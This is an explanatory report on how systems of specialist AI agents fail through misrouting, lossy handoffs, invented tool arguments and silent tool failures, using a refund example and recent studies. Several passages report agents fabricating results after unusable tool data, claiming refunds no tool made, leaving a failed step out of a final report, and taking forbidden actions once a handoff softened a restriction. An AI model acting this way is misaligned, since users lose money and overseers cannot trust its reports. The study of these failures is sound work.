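# Reliability failures in systems of specialist AI agents

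## What is a system of specialist agents, and where can it fail?

A system of specialist agents is software in which several instances of a language model, each with a narrow job and its own tools, share the work on one request. In a customer-service product, for example, one instance may look up accounts, another read orders and a third issue refunds. A coordinating component decides which instance handles each task. These systems can fail on ordinary inputs, without an attack. An agent may call a tool that does not exist, accept bad data from a database, or issue a correct refund to the wrong person. An attacker can cause some of the same failures deliberately by planting instructions in text that an agent will read (a prompt injection).

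A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It can explain how refunds work and draft a confirmation of one, but it needs tools to check whether a shop charged a card twice or to send the money back. Tools are functions outside the model that read data or change something. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends tools in its developer guide *How tool use works* for actions with side effects, such as updating a record, and for data too recent or private to be in the model's training data. An agent is a model that calls tools and reads the results in a loop until it has a final answer.

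### Anatomy of a tool call

A developer first defines the tool. In OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, a definition has a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and an argument schema, a machine-readable list of the inputs and their types. A refund tool might have the name `issue_refund`, the description "Return money for a card charge", and a schema with a charge number (text) and an amount (a number). The definition goes into the model's context, which is all the input the model receives when it decides what to do: instructions, conversation, messages from other agents and earlier results.

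The application then sends the model the customer's message and these descriptions. The model can reply with a structured call instead of prose, containing the tool's name and a value for each argument. Ordinary code in the application reads those values, runs the operation and labels the output, called the payload, with the call's identifier. The application adds the payload to the context and queries the model again, and the model either answers the customer or writes another call.

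According to Anthropic, the model "never runs anything on its own". It also never receives the tool's code, so its only information about the payment service comes from the schema and the payload.

This leaves room for error in the call itself. OpenAI's strict mode makes every call fit the schema, so the charge number will be text and the amount will be a number, but the charge number can still be wrong. When the application already has an order number, OpenAI advises developers to drop that argument and let code supply the value, so the model can't get it wrong. The model can also mislead the user in its reply by writing "your refund is on its way" without a payload to back it up, because it generates that sentence the same way as any other text.

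A connector is a tool that links agents to an outside system such as a customer database, a mailbox or a payment service. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open-source standard for these links, and its documentation compares it to a USB-C port. In July 2026, the project behind the standard reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The *Tools* part of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines a request that lists the tools a server offers and a request that calls one of them. Each listed tool has a name and an argument schema, and each result can carry an `isError` flag that marks a failed operation.

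MCP standardises the form of the exchange and leaves the content to whoever runs the server. A server can also publish a schema for its results, and the program receiving them should check them against it, but a refund amount of 48 passes that check whether or not 48 is correct. The July 2026 version dropped sessions, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to link one call to the next. To keep a shopping basket between calls, for example, the server returns an identifier that the model must include in the next call. The project's developers found this better than state hidden in the connection, since the model can see the identifier and pass it from tool to tool. That seems right, but it also means the model can copy the wrong identifier.

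### Dividing the work

Giving every tool to one agent is often the better design, and both OpenAI and Anthropic tell developers to start there. But Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that an agent with more than about 20 tools often struggles to pick the right one, and that an agent with 40 or more, spread across a customer database, a marketing platform and a messaging platform, tends to confuse similar operations. Separate agents can also keep the context shorter. In one of the article's examples, an order lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of purchase history to a conversation about a technical fault. A separate order agent can read the history and pass on only the 50 to 100 relevant tokens.

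A specialist is a model-based agent with a narrow role, its own instructions and its own tools. The orchestrator, which can be a model or ordinary code, splits a request, assigns the parts and combines the results. The router is the part of the orchestrator that decides which specialist or tool handles a task.

Control can move between these components in more than one way. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes a triage agent that passes a conversation to a billing agent or a refund agent, which then replies to the customer directly. In the alternative design, a manager keeps the conversation and calls specialists as tools. OpenAI uses "handoff" only for the transfer of control, but in a wider sense the word means the message and data that one agent passes to the next, whichever agent replies to the customer.

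Anthropic estimates that systems of several agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, and it has seen teams build elaborate systems that lost context at every handoff. Context is lost when one agent summarizes its work for the next. A 100-token summary can spare the next agent 2,000 irrelevant tokens, but it helps only if it keeps the information that agent needs.

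### A refund of 48 euros

Suppose a shop has charged a customer's card twice for one order, 48 euros each time, and the customer writes in to ask for one of the charges back. A system with a router and three specialists handles the request. When everything works, the run looks like this:

| Component | What it can reach | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | The list of specialists | Recognises a billing problem and starts with the account specialist | The customer's message |
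| Account specialist | Customer-database connector | Finds the customer's record | The customer number |
| Order specialist | Order-system connector | Finds one order with two charges | The number of the duplicate charge and the amount |
| Payments specialist | A test payment service and the live one | Refunds 48 euros, once, on the live service | A confirmation to the customer |

The test service is a copy that accepts the same calls and moves no money, so that developers can rehearse.

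Each step here is simple, but the run can go wrong at any of them, even before a specialist has started. A router that reacts to the word "refund" may assign the message to a specialist in returned goods, which sends a courteous, fluent reply with a postage label for an item the customer wants to keep. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OrchestraBench*, a benchmark for orchestration failures, that a misrouted task still produces a plausible-looking response, so the people running the system may never learn of the mistake.

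If the router correctly picks the account specialist, that agent has to search the customer database. Suppose the search tool requires an email address, but the customer gave only a name. The model may invent a plausible email address, which satisfies the tool's schema. Inventing an argument in this way is one kind of tool hallucination. The term also covers calling a nonexistent or unsuitable tool and claiming a result that no tool returned.

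A search with real arguments can still lead an agent to the wrong account, because two customers may share a name and a postcode and the database has to list one of them first. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added such a namesake to a retail benchmark in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. When the lookup returned the namesake first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The facts the agent held in those conversations could all be true, but they were about the wrong customer.

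Next, the order specialist asks the order system for the charges on the order. The connector may return a copy of the data from before the second charge, or cut the list off after the first line. Either way, the payload contains only one charge of 48 euros, so the specialist reasonably reports that there is no duplicate. This failure is a bad payload, caused by the connector rather than the model.

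The payments specialist works from the handoff, with its own context and perhaps no access to the order system. If the order specialist has wrongly passed on both charges as duplicates, the payments specialist can refund 96 euros without detecting the mistake. An error in a handoff causes harm when nothing downstream corrects it. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of agents that debate a question over several rounds. They found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, while failures to recover from an error appeared in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones. At least one agent in a debate has the job of objecting, but none of the specialists that handle the refund in sequence has that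 job unless a developer adds a check.

Even after a flawless handoff, the payments specialist can call the wrong payment service. If it calls the test service, the payload will show a successful refund, and the customer will get a confirmation but no money. In the reverse mistake, a test run calls the live service and pays out real euros. Using the wrong environment or the wrong account is wrong-context execution, which means carrying out a valid action on the wrong record, for the wrong user, in the wrong environment or on outdated state.

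### Signalled and silent failure

Some of these failures produce an error message and others do not, and the difference matters for what an agent does next. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) defines this difference formally. For a query *q* and a payload *z*, *V_q(z)* is 1 if *z* contains valid and usable data for *q*, and 0 otherwise. A tool has failed whenever *V_q(z)* = 0. The failure is signalled if the response reports that the call did not succeed, as with a timeout or a server error. It is silent ("unsignalled" in the paper) if the response still has a success-like status. The paper's silent cases are values that are corrupted, redacted or out of date, results that are empty or cut off, and responses that lack the relevant field.

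Validity depends on the query as well as the payload. A customer's complete and accurate record is an invalid answer if the question was about another customer with the same name. The definition therefore covers the wrong-account case, which is harder to detect than a corrupted value because nothing in the payload looks broken.

Sethi and colleagues made Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, call a tool that returned unusable data. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value the data could not support or blamed a made-up policy. Under a typical deployment prompt, the model never answered dishonestly when the failure was signalled, but it did so in up to 45.3% of cases when the failure was silent, depending on the type of failure. The rate after signalled failures is probably higher in longer tasks. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested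 four agents on multi-step work with real files and databases. The agents asserted wrong answers in 6 to 15% of runs with a visible error, depending on the error, and in 38% of runs with truncated but plausible data.

A signal also has to reach the model. Under MCP, the program that connects the model to the server should pass on errors in running a tool, and may pass on errors in the request itself, such as a call to an unknown tool. But according to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the documentation for one of the software kits, the model never sees errors in the request. So a failure can appear in a server's logs but not in the context of the agent that has to deal with it.

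A crash is easier to handle than a plausible wrong answer. It stops the run at a known step, before anyone has acted on the result, and the orchestrator can try again or call a person. In one run that Kaynar and colleagues describe, a truncated read returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Whoever receives that number, whether a person or the next specialist, has no reason to question it. In the shop, the wrong reply that no duplicate charge exists closes the case and leaves no error in any log. The first person likely to notice is the customer, on checking a bank statement. Someone then has to work out which of four components went wrong, using a record in which each appears to have done its job.

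Crashes can also cause harm, at least when the tool changes something. If a refund call times out, the timeout signals a failure but doesn't show whether the money moved.

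## Why does work go to the wrong specialist or arrive incomplete?

A router has to choose a specialist before anyone has looked anything up. In the refund example, it has only the customer's message, perhaps a category the customer picked on a web form, and a short description of each specialist. The specialist then has to work with whatever information arrives with the task.

### How routers decide

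The simplest router follows a fixed rule, such as sending every message to the account specialist first. This takes little compute and is predictable, and it suits a shop where nearly every request starts with finding a customer's record. It goes wrong whenever a customer asks for something the developer didn't plan for.

Other routers match keywords or flags. A flag is a label that comes with the request, like the "Returns" category on the shop's web form. A customer who finds no category for double charges may pick "Returns" as the closest, and the router then sends the request to the returned-goods specialist without checking the message.

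A text-similarity router compares the whole message with a sample description of each route. One common method, TF-IDF, scores the words that two texts share and gives rare words more weight. Word counts ignore negation, so the router may send "I don't want to return the shoes or send anything back, you just charged me twice" to returns, even though "charged" and "twice" raise the score for billing.

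The router can also be a language model that reads the message and the specialists' descriptions and picks a specialist. It handles negation and odd phrasing better but requires an extra model call. It still depends on the descriptions, so if the developer has written "handles refunds" for both the payments specialist and the returned-goods specialist, the model has to guess.

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues compared these methods in OrchestraBench's routing experiment, which is separate from the benchmark's tests of how injected errors spread. Each of the 26 cases describes a task that the router must send down one of four routes: call a tool directly, run code, split the task up, or answer by reasoning alone. The flags match what the task needs in 16 cases. In the other 10, they are missing or misleading, but the description still makes the intent clear.

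| Router | All 26 cases | 16 cases with correct flags | 10 cases with missing or misleading flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (always the same route) | 23% | 25% | 20% |
| Keywords and flags | 62% | 100% | 0% |
| Text similarity (TF-IDF) | 92% | 88% | 100% |
| Model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the ten hard cases, the flag router did worse than the fixed rule, which got two right by luck. The similarity router routed all ten correctly without a language model, though it missed two of the cases where the flags were correct. So the flag router failed on these cases because it didn't use the task description, and even crude use of the description was enough to fix that.

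Chen and colleagues built the ten cases as a worst case for flags, so the results don't show that flag routers usually fail. They also labelled all 26 cases themselves, without a second annotator. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 28% for the flag router and from 72 to 100% for the model router. The routes are ways of handling a task rather than specialists with overlapping jobs, so the experiment doesn't cover two specialists who both handle refunds. How well a flag router works for a real shop depends on how often the shop's own flags are wrong. If 2% of customers pick a misleading category, a flag router will misroute roughly 2% of messages, which the shop may find acceptable.

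### What a handoff leaves out

Work can reach the right specialist without the information that specialist needs. In ordinary software, components exchange typed fields, and the receiver can reject a message that has no charge number. Agents often pass prose instead. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the receiver can then rely only on getting roughly the expected content, most of the time. The meaning can also drift over several exchanges with no obvious error in any one of them. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) note in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, that coordination problems are much older than language models. The difference they see is that developers now specify roles in natural language and leave the communication rules implicit.

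Suppose the order system in the refund example lists one of the two 48-euro charges as settled and the other as pending. A pending charge is a hold on the card, and the bank may release it without the shop ever receiving the money. The order specialist notices the difference and writes a short handoff.

| In the order specialist's context | In its handoff |
|---|---|
| Charge 7731: 48 euros, settled. Charge 7732: 48 euros, pending | "Two charges of 48 euros" |
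| "Probably a duplicate, not confirmed" | "Duplicate charge" |
| "Do not refund until 7732 settles" | "Refund 48 euros; the second charge should settle soon" |

The payments specialist queries the payment service for refundable charges, finds only the settled one and refunds it. Three days later the bank releases the hold, and the customer has the goods for free. The handoff replaced the charge numbers and statuses with a sentence of prose, dropped the word "probably" and turned the instruction to wait into a remark about timing, but it contained no outright invention.

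*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in 36 scenarios from fields such as scheduling, customer support and medical administration. Each scenario contained facts that the next agent needed, along with qualifiers that restricted who could see those facts or marked them as uncertain, such as "probably" and "not confirmed". A judge model scored how well summaries preserved the facts and qualifiers, from 0 (absent) to 1 (intact). The qualifiers scored about 0.80 in free-form summaries but about 0.57 under a 25-word limit, while the facts stayed close to 1.

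The two scores were almost uncorrelated across individual handoffs, so a summary can contain the key facts and still have lost every caveat. Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy, so their later tests counted leaked secrets rather than wrong payments. In those tests, a single agent that could read the full limiting phrases leaked more often than agents working from a handoff, so keeping a caveat does not ensure that an agent will follow it.

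*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents still obey a restriction after it is passed on in a handoff. A reviewer agent correctly found that an action was forbidden, for example because approval to share a document was missing. A separate model call then wrote a handoff, and an executor agent chose an action from it without seeing the full policy. When the handoff kept the restriction unchanged, no executor took a forbidden action. When the handoff left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out, the restriction was no longer binding in 76.7% of cases, and the executor took the forbidden action in 60.8%. In one example, the handoff mentioned the approval but called it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline.

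These rates are high partly because of how the experiment was designed. Sun and colleagues set up each writer to produce a particular kind of handoff, and their executor's baseline policy was to proceed despite mere caveats. The rates measure how much damage such a handoff does once it exists, but are little evidence of how often agents write one unprompted.

Sun and colleagues took 64 damaged handoffs, which had led to forbidden actions in 85.2% of runs, and restored four items: the stop label, the unmet condition, who can resolve it, and what to do meanwhile. Forbidden actions fell to zero. In a related test, restoring the stop label alone was enough, whereas restoring only the unmet condition left the rate at 73.4%. In the shop, this suggests that "STOP: no refund yet" would help more than "charge 7732 is pending". Telling the executor to check its authorisation cut forbidden actions to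 1.6%, but the handoff was still damaged for any later agent that reuses it.

Longer chains have a further problem, because each agent may summarise the previous agent's summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this in 56 small game-like worlds with hidden rules. A single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the chain, eight agents played one round each, and each inherited only a note of up to 300 characters from the agent before. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

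Liu then tested what caused the loss. When each new agent received the complete record, the loss disappeared, so changing agents did not itself cause it. When agents still received only 300 characters, but the writer of each note could read the full record of earlier rounds, the chain recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Most of the damage therefore came from summarising summaries. Asking the writer to record evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little. A charge number is easier to pass on than a rule that takes several rounds to work out, so this problem probably affects a refund less than a dispute that has run for weeks. The simple remedy for both is to write each handoff from the original data rather than the previous handoff.

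### MAST and the frequency of each failure

Experiments like these show that a failure can happen, but developers also want to know which failures are common. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual starting point, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The latest version, from October 2025, covers 1,642 traces (complete records of a run) from coding, mathematics and general assistance tasks in seven frameworks, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev. Human experts developed the categories on a smaller set of traces and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the labels at scale.

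MAST has fourteen failure modes in three categories. The shares below are from the latest version.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Breaking the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside the agent's role | 1.5% |
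| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (24%) | Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

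The category name "misalignment between agents" can mislead, because its largest mode is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which a single agent can do alone. The modes closest to losing information in a handoff are withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, and together they make up less than 3%. In the paper's example of withholding, an agent in charge of a phone app finds that the login needs a phone number as the username. It doesn't tell the supervising agent, which keeps sending an email address, and the task fails after several rounds.

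The figure of under 3% is probably too low, because a missing caveat is harder to spot in a trace than a repeated step. A reader would have to remember that the caveat was there fifty messages earlier. *MASIF* (2026) gives some support for this. It combines 1,048 MAST traces with 780 new ones, and a model inspected every step for faults. Human auditors then found 21 more faults, and evidence lying far apart in the trace was among the main reasons for missed or disputed cases.

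Published breakdowns of MAST also disagree because Cemri and colleagues revised the paper. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives the older split of 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30%, based on just over 200 traces. *Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed checks on handoffs, leaves out the shares of individual failure modes because of the revision. MAST's overall failure rates, which ranged from 41 to 87% depending on the framework, come from benchmark tasks. More seriously, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov present them as failure rates in production.

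Cemri and colleagues also used old models: GPT-4 and Claude 3 series models, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all several generations behind those of late 2026. The fourteen modes are still a useful checklist, but their shares were measured on systems that few developers would build today.

Newer studies find a different mix of failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST's labels to failed runs of a system in which an agent can consult a stronger model, and the main errors were ignored input from another agent and incorrect verification. Ignored input made up only 1.9% of failures in MAST, but it can evidently be a main error in a system with a different design. It was common on software tasks when something outside the agent decided that it should get advice, and much rarer on customer-service tasks.

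Other failures fall outside MAST. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures from published papers and from software faults reported on GitHub into 65 types. About 63% of the GitHub cases belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. That figure is rough, since for 50 of the cases, matching by type gave 66% but a closer reading gave 78%. MAST is still more detailed on coordination between agents, which matters most for routing and handoffs. Even there, giving each failure only one label can mislead. Pitre and colleagues allow several labels for a failed debate because its causes often interact.

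### Eleven agents in a simulated company

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EntCollabBench, a benchmark modelled on a business in which each department has its own systems and permissions, a setting that MAST's traces and the handoff experiments don't much resemble. It has eleven specialist agents in six departments: IT, human resources, customer service, shared services, engineering and an approval centre. Each agent has its own memory and login credentials, and the servers reject calls to systems outside its role. To get work done in those systems, an agent has to use a delegation tool to message another agent.

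Each of the benchmark's 300 tasks needs at least two departments. In 200 of them, the agents change records, send emails or edit code. In the other 100, they approve or reject requests under written policies. The instructions describe what the business wants, and the agents usually have to work out who should do what. There is no central router, so each agent decides where to send work. A task counts as solved only if every agent involved did its part. For the group of 200, three models judge this by majority vote, based on the agents' actions and the changes in the databases. The vote matched human annotators in 97 of 100 checked cases.

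Yu and colleagues tested twelve models available by May 2026. The table below shows five of the stronger results. Its last two columns cover the 40 multi-stage workflows.

| Model | All tasks solved | Stages passed | Whole multi-stage workflows passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62% | 78% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 70% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 69% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 63% | 45% |
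| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 42% | 5% |

Later models would probably do better, and the ranking is less interesting than the gap between how often individual agents succeed and how often the whole system does. With strong models, individual agents often did their own part correctly more than 80% of the time. Some of the gap is expected, because if four agents each succeed 88% of the time, independently, all four will succeed only 60% of the time. But failures were also concentrated in the last stage. In three-stage workflows, 77.3% of runs got through the first stage, 61.4% through the second and 24.5% through the third. About four in five of the runs that passed the first stage also passed the second, but only about two in five of those passed the third.

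In the last stage, an agent often has to send an email, schedule a meeting and pass the remaining work to a colleague. GPT-5.4's agent for this job passed 10 of 31 attempts. In one run, it gave the calendar tool an email address instead of the required calendar ID. The tool returned an error, but the agent carried on and left the failure to schedule the meeting out of its final report.

Some agents never called the specialist they needed and tried to do the work themselves without the right tools. Others delegated with too little information. One asked the knowledge-base specialist to create an article but didn't include the text, and when the specialist asked for it, the run ended with no reply. A developer agent asked the testing agent to edit a file on a code branch before creating the branch, and never repeated the request afterward. Agents also created new records when they couldn't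 find the ones they were supposed to update, which is a form of wrong-context execution.

The knowledge-base specialist had the lowest pass rate of the operational roles. Across the models tested, it passed 64% of the time when it started the task and about 46% when another agent did. Yu and colleagues read the traces and attributed many of these failures to earlier agents that sent incomplete instructions, named the wrong object or never handed over the work. Tasks that start with another agent may also be harder. A company that responded to the low pass rate by rewriting the knowledge-base agent would leave many of the faults unfixed.

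## Why do agents invent tools, arguments and results?

An agent can make up a tool, an argument or a result even when it receives the right task and a complete handoff. Some of these tool hallucinations leave much more evidence than others.

| What the agent invents | In the refund example | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | Calls `reverse_charge`, which doesn't exist, or uses the returns-label tool for a billing problem | Usually reports an error for the missing tool, but may run the unsuitable one |
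| An argument | Searches with an email address guessed from the customer's name | Runs the search, because the guess fits the schema |
| A result | Writes "I've refunded 48 euros" without a successful call | Nothing, because no call arrived |

The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes choosing a nonexistent or irrelevant tool from filling in its arguments wrongly, and treats a false claim of completion as a feature of both. Counting false claims separately is more practical because they need a different check. Code can check a tool's name against a list before anything runs, but catching a false claim means comparing the agent's reply with the log of calls. All three errors start with the agent. An agent may also invent data to fill the gap after a tool returns unusable data, as in Sethi and colleagues' experiment.

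### The station that didn't exist

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an invented argument in a simulated factory. A user asked an agent for trends in how often parts at the bonding station failed to meet their specification. The agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, queried the database for a station called `BOND-1`. The six stations on that line are labelled S1 to S6, and bonding is S4.

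The query was valid, so the database ran it and returned zero rows. The agent took this to mean that the station had recorded no failures and reported that bonding quality was excellent, but bonding had the highest non-conformance rate on the line that week. An empty result can mean either that the station had no defects or that no such station exists, and the payload didn't show which.

Chethan then asked the same model 72 everyday questions, one for each of 12 tools in six simulated industries. The tools accepted any text as an identifier. The model invented an identifier for 31 of the questions (43%), such as `TABLET-PRESS-1` for a station in a drug factory. The rate ranged from 33% in warehousing to 50% in pharmaceuticals and in food and beverage. The rate fell to zero when the schema restricted identifiers to a fixed list.

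It is unclear how many of these inventions went unnoticed. According to Chethan's text, 27 of the 31 produced empty results that the agent misread, and the other four produced database errors. But the results table lists 27 empty results in addition to the 31 inventions, and the outcomes add up to 72 only if the two groups are counted separately. The 43% figure is the same either way, though it comes from one model with one attempt per question.

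Nothing in the free-text schema indicated that bonding was S4. A new employee would have had the same problem, but would probably have asked someone. The model didn't recognise that it couldn't complete the task with the tools and information it had, which Lin and colleagues list as a separate cause of hallucination.

### Why wrong arguments survive

A call to a nonexistent tool normally fails at once, so the agent can pick another tool. If the agent instead gives a real tool a wrong argument, it gets a result back and has to notice that the result is about the wrong thing.

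In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents recover from each mistake. They cut off recorded runs partway through, added a step with a deliberate error, and let the agent continue. The table shows the drop in task completion rate, in percentage points, compared with runs without the added error.

| Model | Loss after a wrong tool | Loss after a wrong argument value |
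|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7 | 13.6 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 4.6 | 20.3 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 7.5 | 23.3 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that agents often correct a wrong tool but blindly trust the response to a wrong argument. That fits the Qwen and InternLM models well. For GPT-4o and the Llama models, the gap between recovery from the two errors is under two points or slightly reversed, too small a difference to mean much with about 200 test cases. The larger Qwen model recovered almost completely from a wrong tool, but after a wrong value it did no better than the smaller one, within the margin of error.

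*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) provides stronger evidence that wrong arguments go uncorrected. Gurram intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. Each altered run was compared with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model. Across 1,085 pairs, the replacement raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In pairs where the altered call executed and no call in the altered run failed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

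In 286 pairs of runs, the answer was right without the replacement and wrong with it. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value, even after receiving a result for a different value. The agent had originally written the correct value itself in 152 of those 157 runs. An agent that invents an argument is probably even less likely to notice the error, since the result will match what it asked for.

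### Tool names that models expect

Poor documentation contributes to these failures, but in tests by Xiong and colleagues, most occurred even with full documentation. When they removed all tool and argument descriptions, Qwen2.5-72B's completion rate fell from 62.0% to 56.9%, and GPT-4o's fell only from 64.9% to 62.4%.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found a larger effect by renaming tools. For each of about 1,000 requests, they gave the model a list of up to ten tools that included the correct one. They prepared six versions of each list. In the renamed version, for example, `send_email` became `msg_dispatch`, but its description still read "Send an email to a recipient".

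The table gives error rates in percent. In the rows marked with an asterisk, an error is a wrong tool or wrong arguments. In the others, it is a wrong or nonexistent tool.

| Change to the tool list | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Correct tool renamed | 50.4 | 31.4 | 26.7 | 19.6 |
| Description reworded | 31.5 | 14.6 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
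| Arguments renamed* | 46.1 | 27.8 | 22.6 | 20.2 |
| All three changed* | 59.6 | 39.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 |
| Similar-looking tools added | 38.0 | 20.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |

The last three models are recent and much stronger than Llama-3.1-8B, and they make far fewer errors with the original names. But renaming alone raised GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate fivefold, to about one request in five. Qi and colleagues ran these models without their extended reasoning mode, so the rates with reasoning could differ.

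The explanation they propose is habit. A model has seen many tools in training and expects an email tool to have a name like `send_email`. To measure the strength of that expectation, Qi and colleagues removed the tool list and asked the model for a call ten times. If *n_t* is the number of times it wrote the tool name *t*, the strength of its habit for the request *q* is

*S(q) = max_t (n_t / 10)*.

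A model that writes `send_email` nine times out of ten scores 0.9. Six models each averaged between 0.61 and 0.78 over 300 requests, so they clearly tended to repeat particular tool names even when they were given no tools.

When the list contained the expected name, Llama-3.1-8B made errors on about 5% of requests, whether its habit was weak or strong. When the correct tool had another name, its error rate rose from 18% in the fifth of requests where the habit was weakest to 79% in the fifth where it was strongest.

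The new names are less helpful, which probably explains part of the increase in errors. `msg_dispatch` is a less clear name for an email tool than `send_email`, and Qi and colleagues deliberately chose names that shared no content words with the originals. But less helpful names don't easily explain why errors rise so steeply with the strength of a habit, which they measured separately, without the new names. They acknowledge that a full test would have to change the strength of a habit while leaving the tools alone, which is difficult in a trained model.

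Habit also explains made-up argument names better than wrong argument values. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of made-up names rose from 8% with the weakest habits to 35% with the strongest, but the rate of wrong values rose only from 8% to 16%. `BOND-1` and the guessed email address are both values. If a shop gave its tools conventional names, its agents would probably call the wrong tool less often, but they could still make up a customer's email address.

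### Fixes that move the errors

Several research groups have tried to reduce tool hallucination by training or steering models. Qi and colleagues tested five of these methods on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B. Relign trains a model to hold back when it is unsure, PALADIN trains it to recover from tool failures, and Gorilla trains it with access to tool documentation. LinSteer and PRISMS adjust a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, without changing its weights.

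All five methods cut errors on the original tool lists, by 8 percentage points on average. With Llama-3.1-8B, Gorilla cut them from 22.7% to 13.2%. But on lists with a renamed tool, Gorilla raised errors from 50.4% to 58.9%. Averaged over all six versions of the lists, four of the methods clearly raised errors, and the change for PRISMS was too small to distinguish from zero.

Qi and colleagues use the term "hallucination escape" for cases where a method lowers the error rate on some tool lists, raises it on others, and leaves the average no lower than before. Similarly, when two related requests shared a tool list and a method corrected an error on one, it introduced a new error on the other 37 to 50% of the time.

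The average weights all six versions of the list equally, and five of them are altered. A company whose tools all have conventional names might still benefit from Gorilla, but the risk is greater for one that connects agents to a dozen outside systems, each with its own naming. The results are a good reason to test a fix on the company's own tools, and again after a supplier renames something.

The errors seem to have moved because the fixes taught the models to use familiar names more confidently, which helps only when the correct names are familiar. Qi and colleagues measured the models' habits again after each fix and found them stronger. The more a fix had strengthened these habits, the more it raised the average error rate (a rank correlation of 0.96 over ten combinations of fix and model).

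Qi and colleagues also tested this by intervention. LinSteer adds a fixed direction to the model's activations. When they removed the part of that direction associated with strong habits, LinSteer kept 4.7 of its 7.6 points of improvement on the original lists, and its effect on the average changed from a 0.7-point increase to a 0.5-point decrease. This is better evidence of cause than the correlation, although it comes from one method on one model.

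Qi and colleagues' own remedy, EscapeGuard, makes the model pay more attention to the tool definitions in its context. A small classifier reads the activations and estimates *P*, the degree of conflict between the model's habit and the list. If *P* is at or below a threshold *τ*, nothing changes. Above it, EscapeGuard changes the attention score *z*, which governs how much weight a word in the context gets when the model writes the next one:

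*z′ = z + λ (P − τ) / (1 − τ)*.

This adjustment applies only to words in tool names and descriptions while the model chooses a tool, and then only to the chosen tool's schema while the model writes the arguments. With the paper's settings of *τ* = 0.6 and *λ* = 1.8, a conflict score of 0.8 adds 0.9 to *z*, which gives those words about two and a half times their previous weight relative to the rest of the context.

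On Llama-3.1-8B, EscapeGuard cut the error rate on renamed tools from 50.4% to 8.6%, and the average over the six versions from 41.4% to 17.2%. It roughly halved the average on the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and it adds only 4 to 6% to the running time. Training on varied tool names, a more conventional approach, reduced Llama's average only to 35.8% and made errors more common when descriptions changed or similar-looking tools appeared.

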